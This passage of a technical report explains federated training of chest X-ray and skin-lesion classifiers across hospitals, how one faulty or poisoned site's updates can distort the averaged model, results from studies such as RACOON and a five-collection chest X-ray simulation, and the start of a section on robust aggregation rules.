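# Federated learning of chest X-ray and dermatoscopy classifiers in hospitals: how one site's updates can corrupt the shared model, and what protects it

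## How hospitals train one image classifier without pooling their images

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several institutions without pooling their data. In medicine the institutions are mostly hospitals, and the model is often an image classifier, a program that takes a chest X-ray or a close-up photograph of a mole and returns the likely diagnosis. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images, which never leave the hospital, and sends the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) to a coordinating server. The server averages these changes and sends the new model back to every hospital. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

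The images stay at each hospital, so whoever runs the server cannot inspect them. A hospital with wrong labels, or an intruder on a hospital's network, can therefore corrupt the model that all the other hospitals use. The amount of damage depends largely on how the updates are averaged and on what each party can observe.

### The classifiers and their images

A chest X-ray classifier usually checks one image for several findings. The networks trained in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) return a separate probability for each of 14 observations, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. A patient may have several of these at once. A dermatoscopy classifier normally assigns a single diagnosis, such as melanoma or a harmless mole (nevus), to a magnified photograph of the skin.

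Much of the research uses three public collections. CheXpert holds 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, all from Stanford Hospital, with labels that a rule-based program extracted from the radiologists' reports. HAM10000 holds 10,015 dermatoscopic images in seven diagnostic classes. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler assembled it from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, as described in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (2018). The training set of ISIC 2019, an international skin-imaging competition, has 25,331 images in eight classes. According to *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (Steppan and Hanke, 2021), the organisers merged HAM10000 with a large collection from Barcelona and a smaller one known as MSK.

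Stanford's collection suggests that a big hospital can gather plenty of chest X-rays by itself, but they all come from that hospital's patients and machines. For skin disease, even the number of images is a problem. Twenty years of images from Vienna and Queensland included only 115 dermatofibromas, which are benign skin growths. Tschandl and colleagues blamed the narrow range of available training data for the common pattern of diagnostic systems doing very well in experiments but only moderately in the clinic.

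Nazir and Kaleem (2023), in *Federated Learning for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Neural Networks*, list three obstacles to copying every hospital's images to one place, which are European and American privacy law, hospitals' reluctance to give valuable data to competitors, and the size of the files. Federated training avoids the copying, apparently with little loss of quality. In a test on brain scans, *Federated learning in medicine* reported that ten institutions training this way reached 99% of the quality of a model trained on pooled data.

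The two kinds of classifier are judged by different measures. For chest X-rays the usual one is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy would be misleading because positive cases can be rare. CheXpert's training set has 4,576 examinations marked positive for pneumonia and 167,407 marked negative, so a program that never reported pneumonia would be right on 97% of them but have an AUC of only 0.5. On 200 examinations labelled by three radiologists, Irvin and colleagues' networks reached AUCs of about 0.93 for fluid around the lungs and between 0.81 and 0.86 for collapsed lung tissue.

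Dermatoscopy studies often report balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis, so that a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Moles make up 6,705 of the 10,015 images in HAM10000. A classifier that labeled every image a mole would have an accuracy of 67% but a balanced accuracy of 14%, because it would be right for only one of the seven diagnoses.

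### One round of training

In this report, a site is a participating hospital or clinic, known in the technical literature as a client. Training proceeds in rounds of four steps each.

1. The server sends every site the current shared model, a list of parameters that for an image classifier often runs to millions.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own images. The software compares the model's answers with the labels on a small batch of images, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and goes on to the next batch, for one or more passes through the collection.
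3. Each site subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is its update, and the site returns it to the server with a count of the images it used.
4. The server combines the updates, adds the result to the old model, and starts the next round.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, ran 101 such rounds for a skin-lesion classifier.

Averaging works better when every site starts from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. The average did better on the full set of digits than either network alone when both had started from the same random values, but it was useless when they had started from different ones. Letting each site train for a while before reporting also reduced traffic, cutting the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100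 compared with reporting after every step.

When federated learning runs on phones, the server picks a random fraction of the devices for each round. Hospital federations are much smaller, typically with 2 to 50 reliable participants, according to *FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022), a set of medical test collections for this kind of research. Normally all the hospitals take part in every round, including any faulty one.

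The formula by which the server combines the updates is the aggregation rule. The standard rule, federated averaging, weights each site by its share of the images:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here wₜ is the shared model at the start of round t, Δₖ is the update from site k, nₖ is the number of images at that site, and n is the total over all sites. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as an average of the sites' whole models, which gives the same result because the weights nₖ/n add up to one.

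### What one bad update does to the average

Take a model with a single parameter and three hospitals that hold 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 images. Their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Hospital | Images | Weight | Honest update | Contribution | Update when C is faulty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.050 | +0.10 | +0.050 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | +0.12 | +0.036 | +0.12 | +0.036 |
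| C | 2,000 | 0.2 | +0.08 | +0.016 | −2.0 | −0.400 |
| New average | | | | **+0.102** | | **−0.314** |

Hospital C, which has the fewest images, has reversed the direction of training for all three. The formula does not cap its influence. A and B together contribute 0.086, so C can make the average equal any value T by sending (T − 0.086) / 0.2, which is −2.93 for T = −0.5. This is why, as Malkani notes, a single corrupted institution can move an averaged model arbitrarily far. In a real model, C could choose a different number for each of the millions of parameters.

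C can also corrupt the shared model by overstating how many images it holds, because the server relies on C's own count to set its weight. If C claims 20,000 images instead of 2,000, its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.71, and the same update of −2.0 drags the average to about −1.40. A and B will start the next round from the damaged model and partly correct it, but C takes part in that round too. The main defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the mean with something less sensitive to outliers, such as a median.

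### Why honest hospitals disagree

In the example, an update of −2.0 stands out beside +0.10 and +0.12. Real updates from honest hospitals vary more than these last two, because the hospitals differ in patients, equipment, labels and numbers of images. Researchers call these differences heterogeneity, or say that the data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Yoo, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning*, sort them into five types, and the public image collections contain examples of most of them.

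The most obvious difference between hospitals' image sets is size. When Cyffers and colleagues divided 23,247 of the ISIC 2019 images among the six centres they came from, the largest centre had 12,413 and the smallest 439. The mix of diagnoses also varies. In HAM10000, moles account for 76% of the Vienna images and 36% of the Queensland images. The Vienna department follows high-risk patients who often have many moles, while the Queensland practice is a primary care clinic whose patients have severe sun damage. The two sites also used different cameras and lighting, so the same disease looks somewhat different in each set.

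Collections of similar images can use different labels. The experiments in *Collaborative Training of Medical Artificial Intelligence Models with non-uniform Labels* (2022) include a German chest X-ray collection that labels fluid around the left and right lungs separately, and the VinDr-CXR collection, which has one label for both.

All this makes faults harder to recognise. A site whose update points away from the other sites' updates may have wrong labels, or it may be the only one that treats a particular kind of patient, in which case its update is the most useful to the shared model.

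### Kinds of poisoning

Researchers classify deliberate corruption by where it enters. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a site's training images or labels, and the site's software, working normally, computes a misleading update from them. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself before the site sends it. The −2.0 in the example looks most like model poisoning, because wrong labels change the direction of training but the software still moves the parameters in small steps.

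*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey of the field, treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, because bad data reaches the server only as a bad update. A defence that withstood any possible update would therefore also protect against poisoned data, but a defence against poisoned data would not necessarily stop other bad updates. The survey also conjectures that model poisoning is strictly more powerful than data poisoning, though no proof was known at the time.

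Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack changes its answers only on a few chosen cases. For example, the model might classify one type of melanoma as harmless and still score well on the test set. Backdoors are targeted attacks in which the wrong answer appears only when an image contains a particular feature. Some attacks fit either description, such as one that harms all but one group of patients. For a hospital, the main difference is that untargeted attacks are easier to notice, because they lower AUC or balanced accuracy, which a targeted attack may barely change.

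A Byzantine site is one whose updates may be arbitrarily wrong, through malice or error. The term comes from distributed computing, where engineers use it for components that can fail in any way. Because it covers the worst case, it is convenient for proofs, but a clinic with a misconfigured scanner is very unlikely to send the most damaging update possible, and a defence built for the worst case may be stricter than such a fault requires.

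### What a site can change and what the server can check

A site receives the complete model in every round, so it can run the model on its own images, examine every parameter, and compare each version with the last. It can also calculate the other sites' combined contribution by subtracting its own. In the example, the shared parameter rises by 0.102 and hospital C contributed 0.016 of that, so A and B together contributed 0.086. In a federation of two, the remainder is the other hospital's weighted update. An attacker with this information can adapt its updates from round to round and make them resemble honest ones in size and spread.

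The site also controls everything that happens before it sends the update, including which images go in, their labels, how the software crops and scales the images, how long training runs, and the image count. According to the survey, an attacker who controls one client may be insignificant among millions of phones but could have an enormous effect among a few institutions.

The server's operator has much less information. The operator can check that an update has the right number of parameters and no impossible values, measure its size, compare it with the other sites' updates and the same site's earlier ones, and test the combined model on any images the coordinator legitimately holds. These checks don't reveal the training images or their labels, or whether the site followed the agreed procedure. The survey's example of an undetectable error is a site whose software inverts the pixels,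 so that black becomes white. Anyone looking at one of the site's images would notice the error, but the operator has no access to them.

Sites can help check the shared model by testing it on their own patients' images and reporting the scores, but a site with wrong labels will score the model against those same labels. Some federations also hide each site's updates from the server, because updates can leak information about patients. This also prevents the operator from comparing updates between sites.

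### Malice, break-ins and mistakes

Most attack experiments assume, at least implicitly, a malicious hospital, where someone with full control of the site wants the shared model to fail, or to fail on certain patients. A milder form of dishonesty is free-riding, which Yoo and colleagues describe as seeking the benefits of the shared model without contributing to it.

When a hospital is hacked, even honest staff lose control of its computers. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence*, cite the ransomware attacks on the Irish health service and Britain's National Health Service as evidence that outdated software leaves hospitals exposed. Those attackers locked computers for money, but an intruder with similar access could change the labels on a hospital's images. Kelly and colleagues warn that the harm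 might become apparent only when somebody tests the finished model.

A site can also corrupt the shared model by mistake. Suppose a clinic's export software numbers the diagnoses in a different order from the one the federation agreed, so that the clinic's code for melanoma means "mole" everywhere else. Every melanoma from the clinic then enters training as a mole. The clinic's images and patient records are correct, so nobody there has a reason to look for a problem. A malicious hospital that swapped the labels on purpose would send exactly the same update, so the server could not tell the two apart. Unlike an attacker, the clinic will not have disguised the error and will fix it once somebody points it out. According to the survey, honest failures will probably do less damage than attacks but be more common.

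Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model on brain MRI scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Doctors at each site had to mark the tumour's parts by hand, following a detailed protocol. The coordinators watched the shared model's scores during training and caught the annotation errors that noticeably lowered them. They missed the errors at Site 48 until training had ended, when they checked the scores site by site, found Site 48's unusually low, and traced the problem to faulty annotations.

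The shared model seems to have suffered little harm. Pati and colleagues attribute this to Site 48's size, since its 46 cases were under 1% of those at the sites that took part in training. A site with a fifth of the images, like hospital C, could do more harm. Experiments with deliberately wrong labels have had conflicting results. *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025) tested models that outline teeth in dental X-rays. With one site's labels corrupted, the federated model still beat both pooled training and the single-site models on every measure but one. *Improving Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Across Clinical Sites* (2023) found that label errors in brain MRI hurt federated training more than pooled training, apparently because each site's copy of the model fitted that site's errors before the server averaged the copies.

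## Federated training in practice: five chest X-ray collections and six German hospitals

A hospital joins a federation hoping for a better classifier than it could train alone, but this exposes its classifier to other sites' mistakes. The size of the improvement depends mostly on how many images the hospital already has and on whose patients the model will be used on. A large simulation with chest X-rays gives the clearest figures for this improvement, while the fullest account of the work involved in training across real hospitals comes from RACOON, a network of German university hospitals.

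### The chest X-ray simulation

Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, took more than 610,000 frontal chest X-rays from five existing collections and treated each collection as a site. The collections were CheXpert from Stanford, VinDr-CXR from two hospitals in Vietnam, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. The sites were virtual, since all the images were stored in one institution's network. A separate computing unit in that network trained on each collection and sent its model parameters to a server for federated averaging. Each round was one pass through every site's training images.

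The model estimated the probability of each of seven labels: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue, consolidation (lung tissue filled with something other than air), pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and no abnormality. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran every experiment with two kinds of network, the convolutional network ResNet50 with about 23 million parameters and a vision transformer with about 86 million. Every site shrank its images to 224 by 224 pixels and adjusted their contrast in the same way.

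The collections still differed. All VinDr-CXR images were taken with the X-ray beam passing from the patient's back to the front, the usual view for a patient who can stand. In CheXpert, 84.5% of the images were taken from front to back, which is common for patients in bed. Fluid around the lungs appears in 41% of CheXpert's images and 4% of VinDr-CXR's. Radiologists labelled all of VinDr-CXR and about a quarter of PadChest by hand, while language-processing programs labelled the rest of PadChest and the other three collections.

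For each collection, the team trained one model on that site's images alone and compared it with the federated model on the same test images. These are the average AUCs over the seven labels for ResNet50:

| Collection | Training images | Trained alone | Federated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 15,000 | 0.887 | 0.944 | +0.057 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 86,524 | 0.774 | 0.797 | +0.023 |
| PadChest | 88,480 | 0.883 | 0.893 | +0.010 |
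| CheXpert | 128,356 | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.000 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 170,153 | 0.828 | 0.827 | −0.001 |

The gain shrinks steadily as the site gets larger. With the vision transformer, the score on VinDr-CXR rose from 0.913 to 0.953, while the score on MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.833 to 0.827.

VinDr-CXR probably gained so much because it has very few examples of some conditions. About 140 of its 18,000 images (0.8%) show collapsed lung tissue, and the AUC for that label rose from 0.784 to 0.912. About 70 show pneumothorax, for which the AUC rose from 0.933 to 0.985. The other four sites had thousands of examples of each condition, except for pneumothorax in PadChest.

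Federated training can leave average performance unchanged but worsen it for some findings at some sites. The AUC for pneumonia on CheXpert fell from 0.764 to 0.738, and the AUC for an enlarged heart on MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.809 to 0.788, although no site had tampered with its updates. A coordinator who took a drop of that size as a sign of tampering would have raised a false alarm.

The benefit of the extra data seems to depend more on the size of the site than on the condition. In the tables published by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, the AUC for pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation rose in both VinDr-CXR and ChestX-ray14, the two smallest collections. The researchers conclude that these three conditions did not benefit, and suspect uneven image and label quality, but their conclusion is roughly true only of the three largest collections.

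Patient records show a similar pattern. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised a small neural network's AUC by 0.06 on average, with the substantial gains mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. It raised the AUC of logistic regression, a much simpler model that needs less data, by only 0.002.

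Updates are usually weighted by number of images, which gives MIMIC-CXR 35% of the influence on the shared model and VinDr-CXR 3%. VinDr-CXR has the most to gain from the federation but can do little to correct a bad update from MIMIC-CXR, the largest site. MIMIC-CXR gains almost nothing, so its staff may have less reason to notice that the shared model has gone wrong.

### Hospitals that took no part in the training

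Hospitals often use models that were trained without their images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested how well models perform in this situation by training on four of the five collections and testing on the fifth, leaving out each collection in turn. To separate the effect of the training data's variety from that of its size, they first gave each of the four training sites 15,000 images, 60,000 in all, and compared the result with models trained on 60,000 images from a single collection.

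The table shows the average AUCs for ResNet50. It leaves out the model trained only on VinDr-CXR, which had just 15,000 training images and did worst on every test.

| Tested on | Federated, four sites | Best single collection | Weakest single collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.870 | 0.869 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.846 (ChestX-ray14) |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.739 | 0.740 (CheXpert) | 0.707 (PadChest) |
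| CheXpert | 0.745 | 0.765 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.730 (PadChest) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.766 | 0.769 (CheXpert) | 0.745 (PadChest) |
| PadChest | 0.828 | 0.824 (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.804 (ChestX-ray14) |

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues take these results as evidence that performance at unseen hospitals depends on the diversity of the training data. The figures support a more modest claim, that federated training did clearly better than a badly chosen single collection and about as well as the best one. The exception was CheXpert, where training on MIMIC-CXR alone scored 0.020 higher. In the four tests that can include a model trained only on MIMIC-CXR, that model averaged 0.798 and the federated models averaged 0.796. But a hospital that receives a model from elsewhere can't easily know in advance which collection will suit its patients, and training on several removes the need to guess.

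Models trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR do well on each other's test sets, seemingly in part because the same program labelled both collections. A model trained on one learns the program's labelling patterns and scores well on tests labelled the same way. Some of the apparent difference between hospitals is therefore a difference in labelling, which is weak evidence of how well the model recognises disease.

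Variety may help because a network trained at only one hospital can exploit any regularity in that hospital's images, including some that are not signs of disease. If bedside X-rays mostly come from very sick patients, for example, the view itself is a clue to illness. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues describe how a model trained on such images could fail at an outpatient clinic, where patients stand. When four hospitals train together, a clue that works at only one of them lowers the error there but tends to raise it elsewhere, so the averaged model should rely more on features that work at all four. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but did not test it directly.

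In a final comparison, the four training sites used all their images. The federated model beat every single-collection model on all five held-out collections, with both kinds of network. It also trained on far more images, between about 318,000 and 474,000 depending on which collection was held out, so this result can't show whether variety or quantity made the difference. The cause hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the finished model. Such a hospital may benefit more than the large sites that trained the model, but it can't observe the training and can only check the model's performance on its own patients.

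### RACOON: contracts, computers and equal votes

Training across real hospitals, unlike virtual sites, requires contracts and can be disrupted by network failures. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, describe what it took to train a model inside RACOON, the German Radiological Cooperative Network, which includes all 38 of the country's university hospitals. They connected six of them, in Berlin, Munich, Essen, Frankfurt, Cologne and Kiel, to a central server. The model outlined three kinds of abnormality on lung CT scans, rather than classifying X-rays: consolidation, fluid around the lungs, and ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch in which the vessels remain visible.

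Each RACOON hospital has its own server, with programs for writing structured reports and marking up images, and a platform called Kaapana that prepares the scans and trains the models. Some hospital networks were so restricted that the engineers had to supply a version of the platform that installs offline. Nightly backups and mismatched graphics drivers interrupted training, and a failure at one hospital could leave the others' machines idle. The engineers had no remote access to the hospitals' servers, so they debugged in long video calls with local IT staff, which they rated their least effective solution. Because faults like these can also disrupt updates, a missing or strange update is weak evidence of an attack.

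RACOON began with the legal work, drawing up a separate contract with each hospital to cover matters such as data processing and ethics. Another contract allowed the platform's engineers to give support on site. The partners also agreed on intellectual property and scientific credit, and classified the shared models as non-patient data so that the hospitals could exchange them. None of the contracts that Bujotzek and colleagues list deals with a site whose data damage the shared model.

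Before training, each hospital computed a statistical summary of its scans. The server combined the summaries and sent the result back so all six could configure their networks identically. Each hospital then trained on 250 batches per round for 1,000 rounds. A wrong summary from one hospital could in principle affect the settings at all six before the first update, although nothing suggests this happened.

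The server gave every hospital the same weight, whatever its number of scans:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 / N) · Σᵢ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the model that site i returns and N is the number of sites, so each of the six hospitals had a weight of about 17%. Bujotzek and colleagues chose this rule to serve all the sites equally. It also prevents a site from gaining influence by exaggerating its image count, but it lets a small faulty site do more harm. In the earlier example with three hospitals, equal weights would move the average to (0.10 + 0.12 − 2.0) / 3, or about −0.59, instead of −0.314.

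### How RACOON looked for bad data

Most of RACOON's checks took place at the hospitals before training. Software compared identifiers to confirm that each annotation belonged to the right scan, and checked that the scans had the expected dimensions, orientation and number of labels. Staff also inspected images and their metadata by eye. These checks catch corrupted or misfiled scans, but not a valid file in which somebody has marked the wrong part of the lung.

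Some bad data passed the automatic checks and was noticeable only because the model did worse at particular sites. The team then had those sites' data inspected manually to find the invalid samples. Bujotzek and colleagues call such data "malicious", but they report no attack and seem to mean any harmful data the checks missed. The glioblastoma federation similarly traced its faulty annotations at Site 48 from a low score at one site.

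A low score is ambiguous, however, because honest hospitals can also annotate differently. Doctors in Munich, Essen and Frankfurt drew the outlines by hand, while those in Berlin, Cologne and Kiel corrected outlines drawn by a model trained on public data. Bujotzek and colleagues blame the difference on specifications that were not detailed enough.

Counting the separate pieces in each annotation revealed the difference. The sites that started from automatic outlines had more pieces, presumably because the software had left small fragments that a person would not bother to draw. This check is easy to run and reveals little about any patient, since a site can report the counts without sending images. It would probably not detect an attacker who moved the outlines but kept their number and size realistic.

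### What the six hospitals gained, and what it cost to add sites

Bujotzek and colleagues compared federated training with two simpler options. In one, a hospital uses only its own model. In the other, called an ensemble, several hospitals each train a model separately and average the models' answers. The researchers ranked the approaches on four measures of how closely the model's outlines matched the doctors'. The best known is the Dice score, which is 0 if the two outlines don't overlap and 1 if they coincide.

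At participating hospitals, a combination of the federated model and the hospital's own model ranked best on average. It reached a Dice score of 0.47 at the three sites with hand-drawn outlines. This is low for a clinical tool, but the task is hard and the team used an untuned, low-resolution version of the network. Hospitals with poor local models gained the most, as in the chest X-ray simulation.

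Hospitals lost surprisingly little performance by staying out of the federation. When a hospital with hand-drawn outlines combined its own model with a federated model trained by the others, the Dice score was 0.46. The outside federated model alone ranked below an ensemble that included the hospital's own model, but above an ensemble of only the other hospitals' models. Keeping a local model also offers some protection, because a corrupt shared model then supplies only part of the answer, and a sudden disagreement between the two would give staff a reason to investigate. Bujotzek and colleagues did not test the combination for that purpose.

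Adding hospitals sometimes made the model worse. A measure of the distance between the predicted and true outlines averaged 128 mm when the three sites with hand-drawn outlines trained together, and also when the three sites with automatic first drafts did. It rose to 136 mm when all six trained together. The average error in volume was 6.2 for the first group, 2.0 for the second, and 10.1 for all six. The Dice score for all six, 0.44, lay between the two groups' scores. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the damage is uncertain, but Bujotzek and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute it to heterogeneity.

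This makes it harder for a coordinator to decide whether to exclude a site. The shared model may improve when a hospital leaves, even if the hospital did nothing wrong and merely marks its scans differently. Bujotzek and colleagues suggest developing automatic tests to assess sites before they join. Such tests could keep out some faulty data, but they might also exclude hospitals with unusual patients.

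### Melanoma on tissue slides

The closest German study in dermatology is *Federated Learning for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence in Melanoma Diagnostics* (Haggenmüller, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024). It used 1,025 tissue slides from 923 patients at six university hospitals to train a network to distinguish invasive melanomas from moles. Pathologists examine such slides under a microscope after a surgeon has removed the suspicious spot, so the results don't carry over directly to dermatoscopy. The study also simulated the federation on one computer instead of running it across the hospitals.

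Five hospitals supplied 586 slides for training and another 103 for an internal test. The sixth supplied 336 slides for an external test. The team compared a federated model with one trained on pooled slides and with an ensemble of five models, one per hospital.

| Method | AUC, internal test | AUC, external test | Melanomas detected, internal | Melanomas detected, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
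| Pooled | 0.902 | 0.905 | 84% | 94% |
| Federated | 0.858 | 0.913 | 60% | 81% |
| Ensemble | 0.887 | 0.923 | 84% | 96% |

The federated model had a lower AUC than the model trained on pooled data at the hospitals that had supplied the training slides, but a higher AUC at the new hospital. Haggenmüller and colleagues suggest that the federated model had not finished converging, which may have kept it from adapting too closely to the first five hospitals.

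The evidence for both differences is weaker than their reported high significance suggests. The test compared 1,000 random resamplings of the same slides, which can make even a small difference look significant. The 95% confidence intervals for the external AUCs overlap almost completely (0.881 to 0.941 for the federated model and 0.870 to 0.933 for the pooled one).

The last two columns matter more to a patient. The federated model missed about 15 of the 37 melanomas in the internal test, against 6 for the pooled model, and about 27 of 142 in the external test, against 9, but it raised fewer false alarms. AUC does not depend on the cut-off between "melanoma" and "mole", so a model can have the better AUC and still miss more cancers. A lower cut-off would probably have helped, but choosing one in a federation requires test images from hospitals that may differ in how often they see melanoma.

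Haggenmüller and colleagues also tested what happens if a hospital refuses to share its slides. They trained five more pooled models, each without one of the five hospitals, and all did worse on the external test than the federated model trained with every hospital. Leaving out the largest hospital lowered the pooled model's external AUC from 0.905 to 0.830. If such a hospital would take part only in federated training, its participation could matter more than any difference between the methods.

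The ensemble had the best AUC on the external test and has a safety advantage that Haggenmüller and colleagues don't discuss. It averages probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1, so with five hospitals, one hospital's model can change the combined probability by at most 0.2, whereas federated averaging doesn't limit the size of an update. The coordinator can also test each hospital's model separately and remove a bad one without retraining the rest. However, a hospital using the ensemble must run five networks for every slide, and Haggenmüller and colleagues expect the answers to be harder to explain. In RACOON, federated models also predicted better than ensembles in most comparisons.

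### Counting the real federations

Researchers often call both simulations and live systems "federated learning". Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose that every study state its place on a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. At level 1, researchers split one dataset into artificial sites. At level 2, they pool data from several real hospitals and then divide it again. Level 3 is the first at which separate institutions keep their own data and exchange updates, and level 5 would be continuous, automatic training inside live clinical systems. By this scale, the chest X-ray simulation and the melanoma study are at level 2 and RACOON is at level 3.

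Few studies of federated learning in healthcare involve real clinical use. Santos and Keane cite a 2024 review in which 5.2% of studies involved real clinical application. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review from January 2026, found that 13% involved real-world clinical deployment. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) counted 68 studies up to August 2026. Six trained across real institutions, 34 divided datasets artificially, and 32 simulated a federation using data that already came from different sites (a few studies did more than one of these). Only 12 of the 68 tested the model on an independent outside institution or dataset.

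The proportion depends on what reviewers count. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a review from June 2026, classes 9 of 22 studies as using real multi-site data. A study can meet that standard without training across hospitals, because data from many sites may already be in one place.

But the real federations are quite varied. According to *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, a 2026 review, the glioblastoma federation of 71 institutions improved a publicly available model's Dice score by about 25%. *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* (2025) describes a network of 12 hospitals in eight countries that trained a model to outline lung tumours on CT scans. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (2025) reports that eight German university hospitals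 trained a model for heart CT in 20 rounds. The hospitals encrypted all communication and required a username and password, and the server accepted connections only from approved addresses. These measures keep strangers out but don't detect bad updates from an approved hospital.

A deployment in pathology shows that even a careful scale can be hard to apply. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, connected machines at the university hospitals of Essen, Cologne and Leipzig to a server in Darmstadt. Their software worked over the hospitals' real networks and through their firewalls, relaying all messages via an intermediate computer so that no hospital had to open a port. The slides, however, came from two public datasets that the team had distributed among the hospitals, not from the hospitals' own patients.

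The model outlined types of tissue in breast and bowel cancer. It reached an average Dice score of 0.764 on the breast slides after almost 14 hours of training, and 0.754 on the bowel slides after two and a half hours. A model trained on the pooled bowel slides scored 0.719. Babendererde and colleagues conclude that federation did not reduce performance in their setting, but the bowel experiment had only 12 training cases and 4 test cases, too few to tell whether either method is better.

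Scores differed between hospitals even though nobody had corrupted anything. On the bowel slides, Leipzig scored lowest, at 0.691. Babendererde and colleagues point out that its slides came from Munich, while the other two hospitals had slides from Cologne. On the breast slides, Leipzig scored highest, at 0.854, and Cologne lowest, at 0.661. With seven test cases per hospital, ordinary differences between slides can produce a gap of almost 0.2, so a small federation that investigates every low-scoring site will spend much of its time on honest ones.

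### Chest X-rays and dermatoscopy in 2025 and 2026

All these live federations except the one for heart CT trained models to outline tissue, and none trained a chest X-ray or dermatoscopy classifier. There seems to be no published account from 2025 or 2026 of hospitals training such a classifier by federated averaging on their own patients' images.

The best-known precedent is the EXAM study, in which hospitals in several countries combined chest X-rays with patient records to predict how people with COVID-19 would fare. Flores, Dayan and colleagues presented it in *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (2021). *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, a 2026 review, also lists a 2022 comparison of federated methods for diagnosing COVID-19 using chest X-rays from 42 American and European hospitals.

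Dermatoscopy research still relies on simulated sites, including those of Fed-ISIC2019, a benchmark made from six centres' images. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving skin cancer classification using deep neural networks* (Alfalahi, Karan and colleagues, 2026) divided public images among five virtual clinics and reported an accuracy of 98.88%, higher than with pooled training. In the best configuration, the clinics passed updates around a ring without a central server. One of the two datasets has equal numbers of benign and malignant images, and the virtual clinics' shares of benign images ranged only from 40% to 60%. The accuracy is weak evidence of how a live federation would perform, because real clinics see far fewer cancers than moles and differ more from one another.

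The closest study to a new chest X-ray federation had hospitals retrain a shared model in turn. *AI model adapts adult X-rays for neonates* (Yesil, 2026) summarises this study, in which 30 neonatal intensive care units in 20 countries adapted a model that checks the position of a breathing tube. The model had been trained on adult X-rays, and each unit retrained it on just 50 of its own without sending the images to a central collection. The average error in locating anatomical landmarks fell from 4.30 cm for the adult model to 0.67 cm, compared with 1.29 cm when each unit adapted the model alone. The shared version was more accurate at 29 of the 30 sites.

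The study used old X-rays and did not measure whether babies had fewer complications. In sequential training, no server averages the updates, so a faulty hospital alters the model directly instead of contributing a fraction of the change. Later hospitals may repair some of the damage, unless the faulty hospital trains last.

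## Filtering suspicious updates: tests on chest X-rays and dermatoscopy images

The coordinating server never receives the hospitals' images, but it can compare their updates. If nine hospitals send similar updates and a tenth sends something very different, the server can discard the tenth or give it less weight. *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues, 2022) tested four robust aggregation rules, one of them new, on chest X-rays from CheXpert and dermatoscopy images from HAM10000.

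The filtering rule kept a chest X-ray classifier almost unharmed when four of ten simulated hospitals sent random numbers as their updates. With plain averaging, the classifier did no better than guessing. The rule performed much worse when other researchers tested it on dermatoscopy images grouped by the actual centres they came from.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

The three older rules in the comparison were the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Malkani defines them as follows, where n is the number of sites and f is the number of bad sites the server prepares for.

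- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately, lines up the values the sites sent for it, and uses the middle one.
- The trimmed mean also takes each parameter separately. It discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the other n − 2f.
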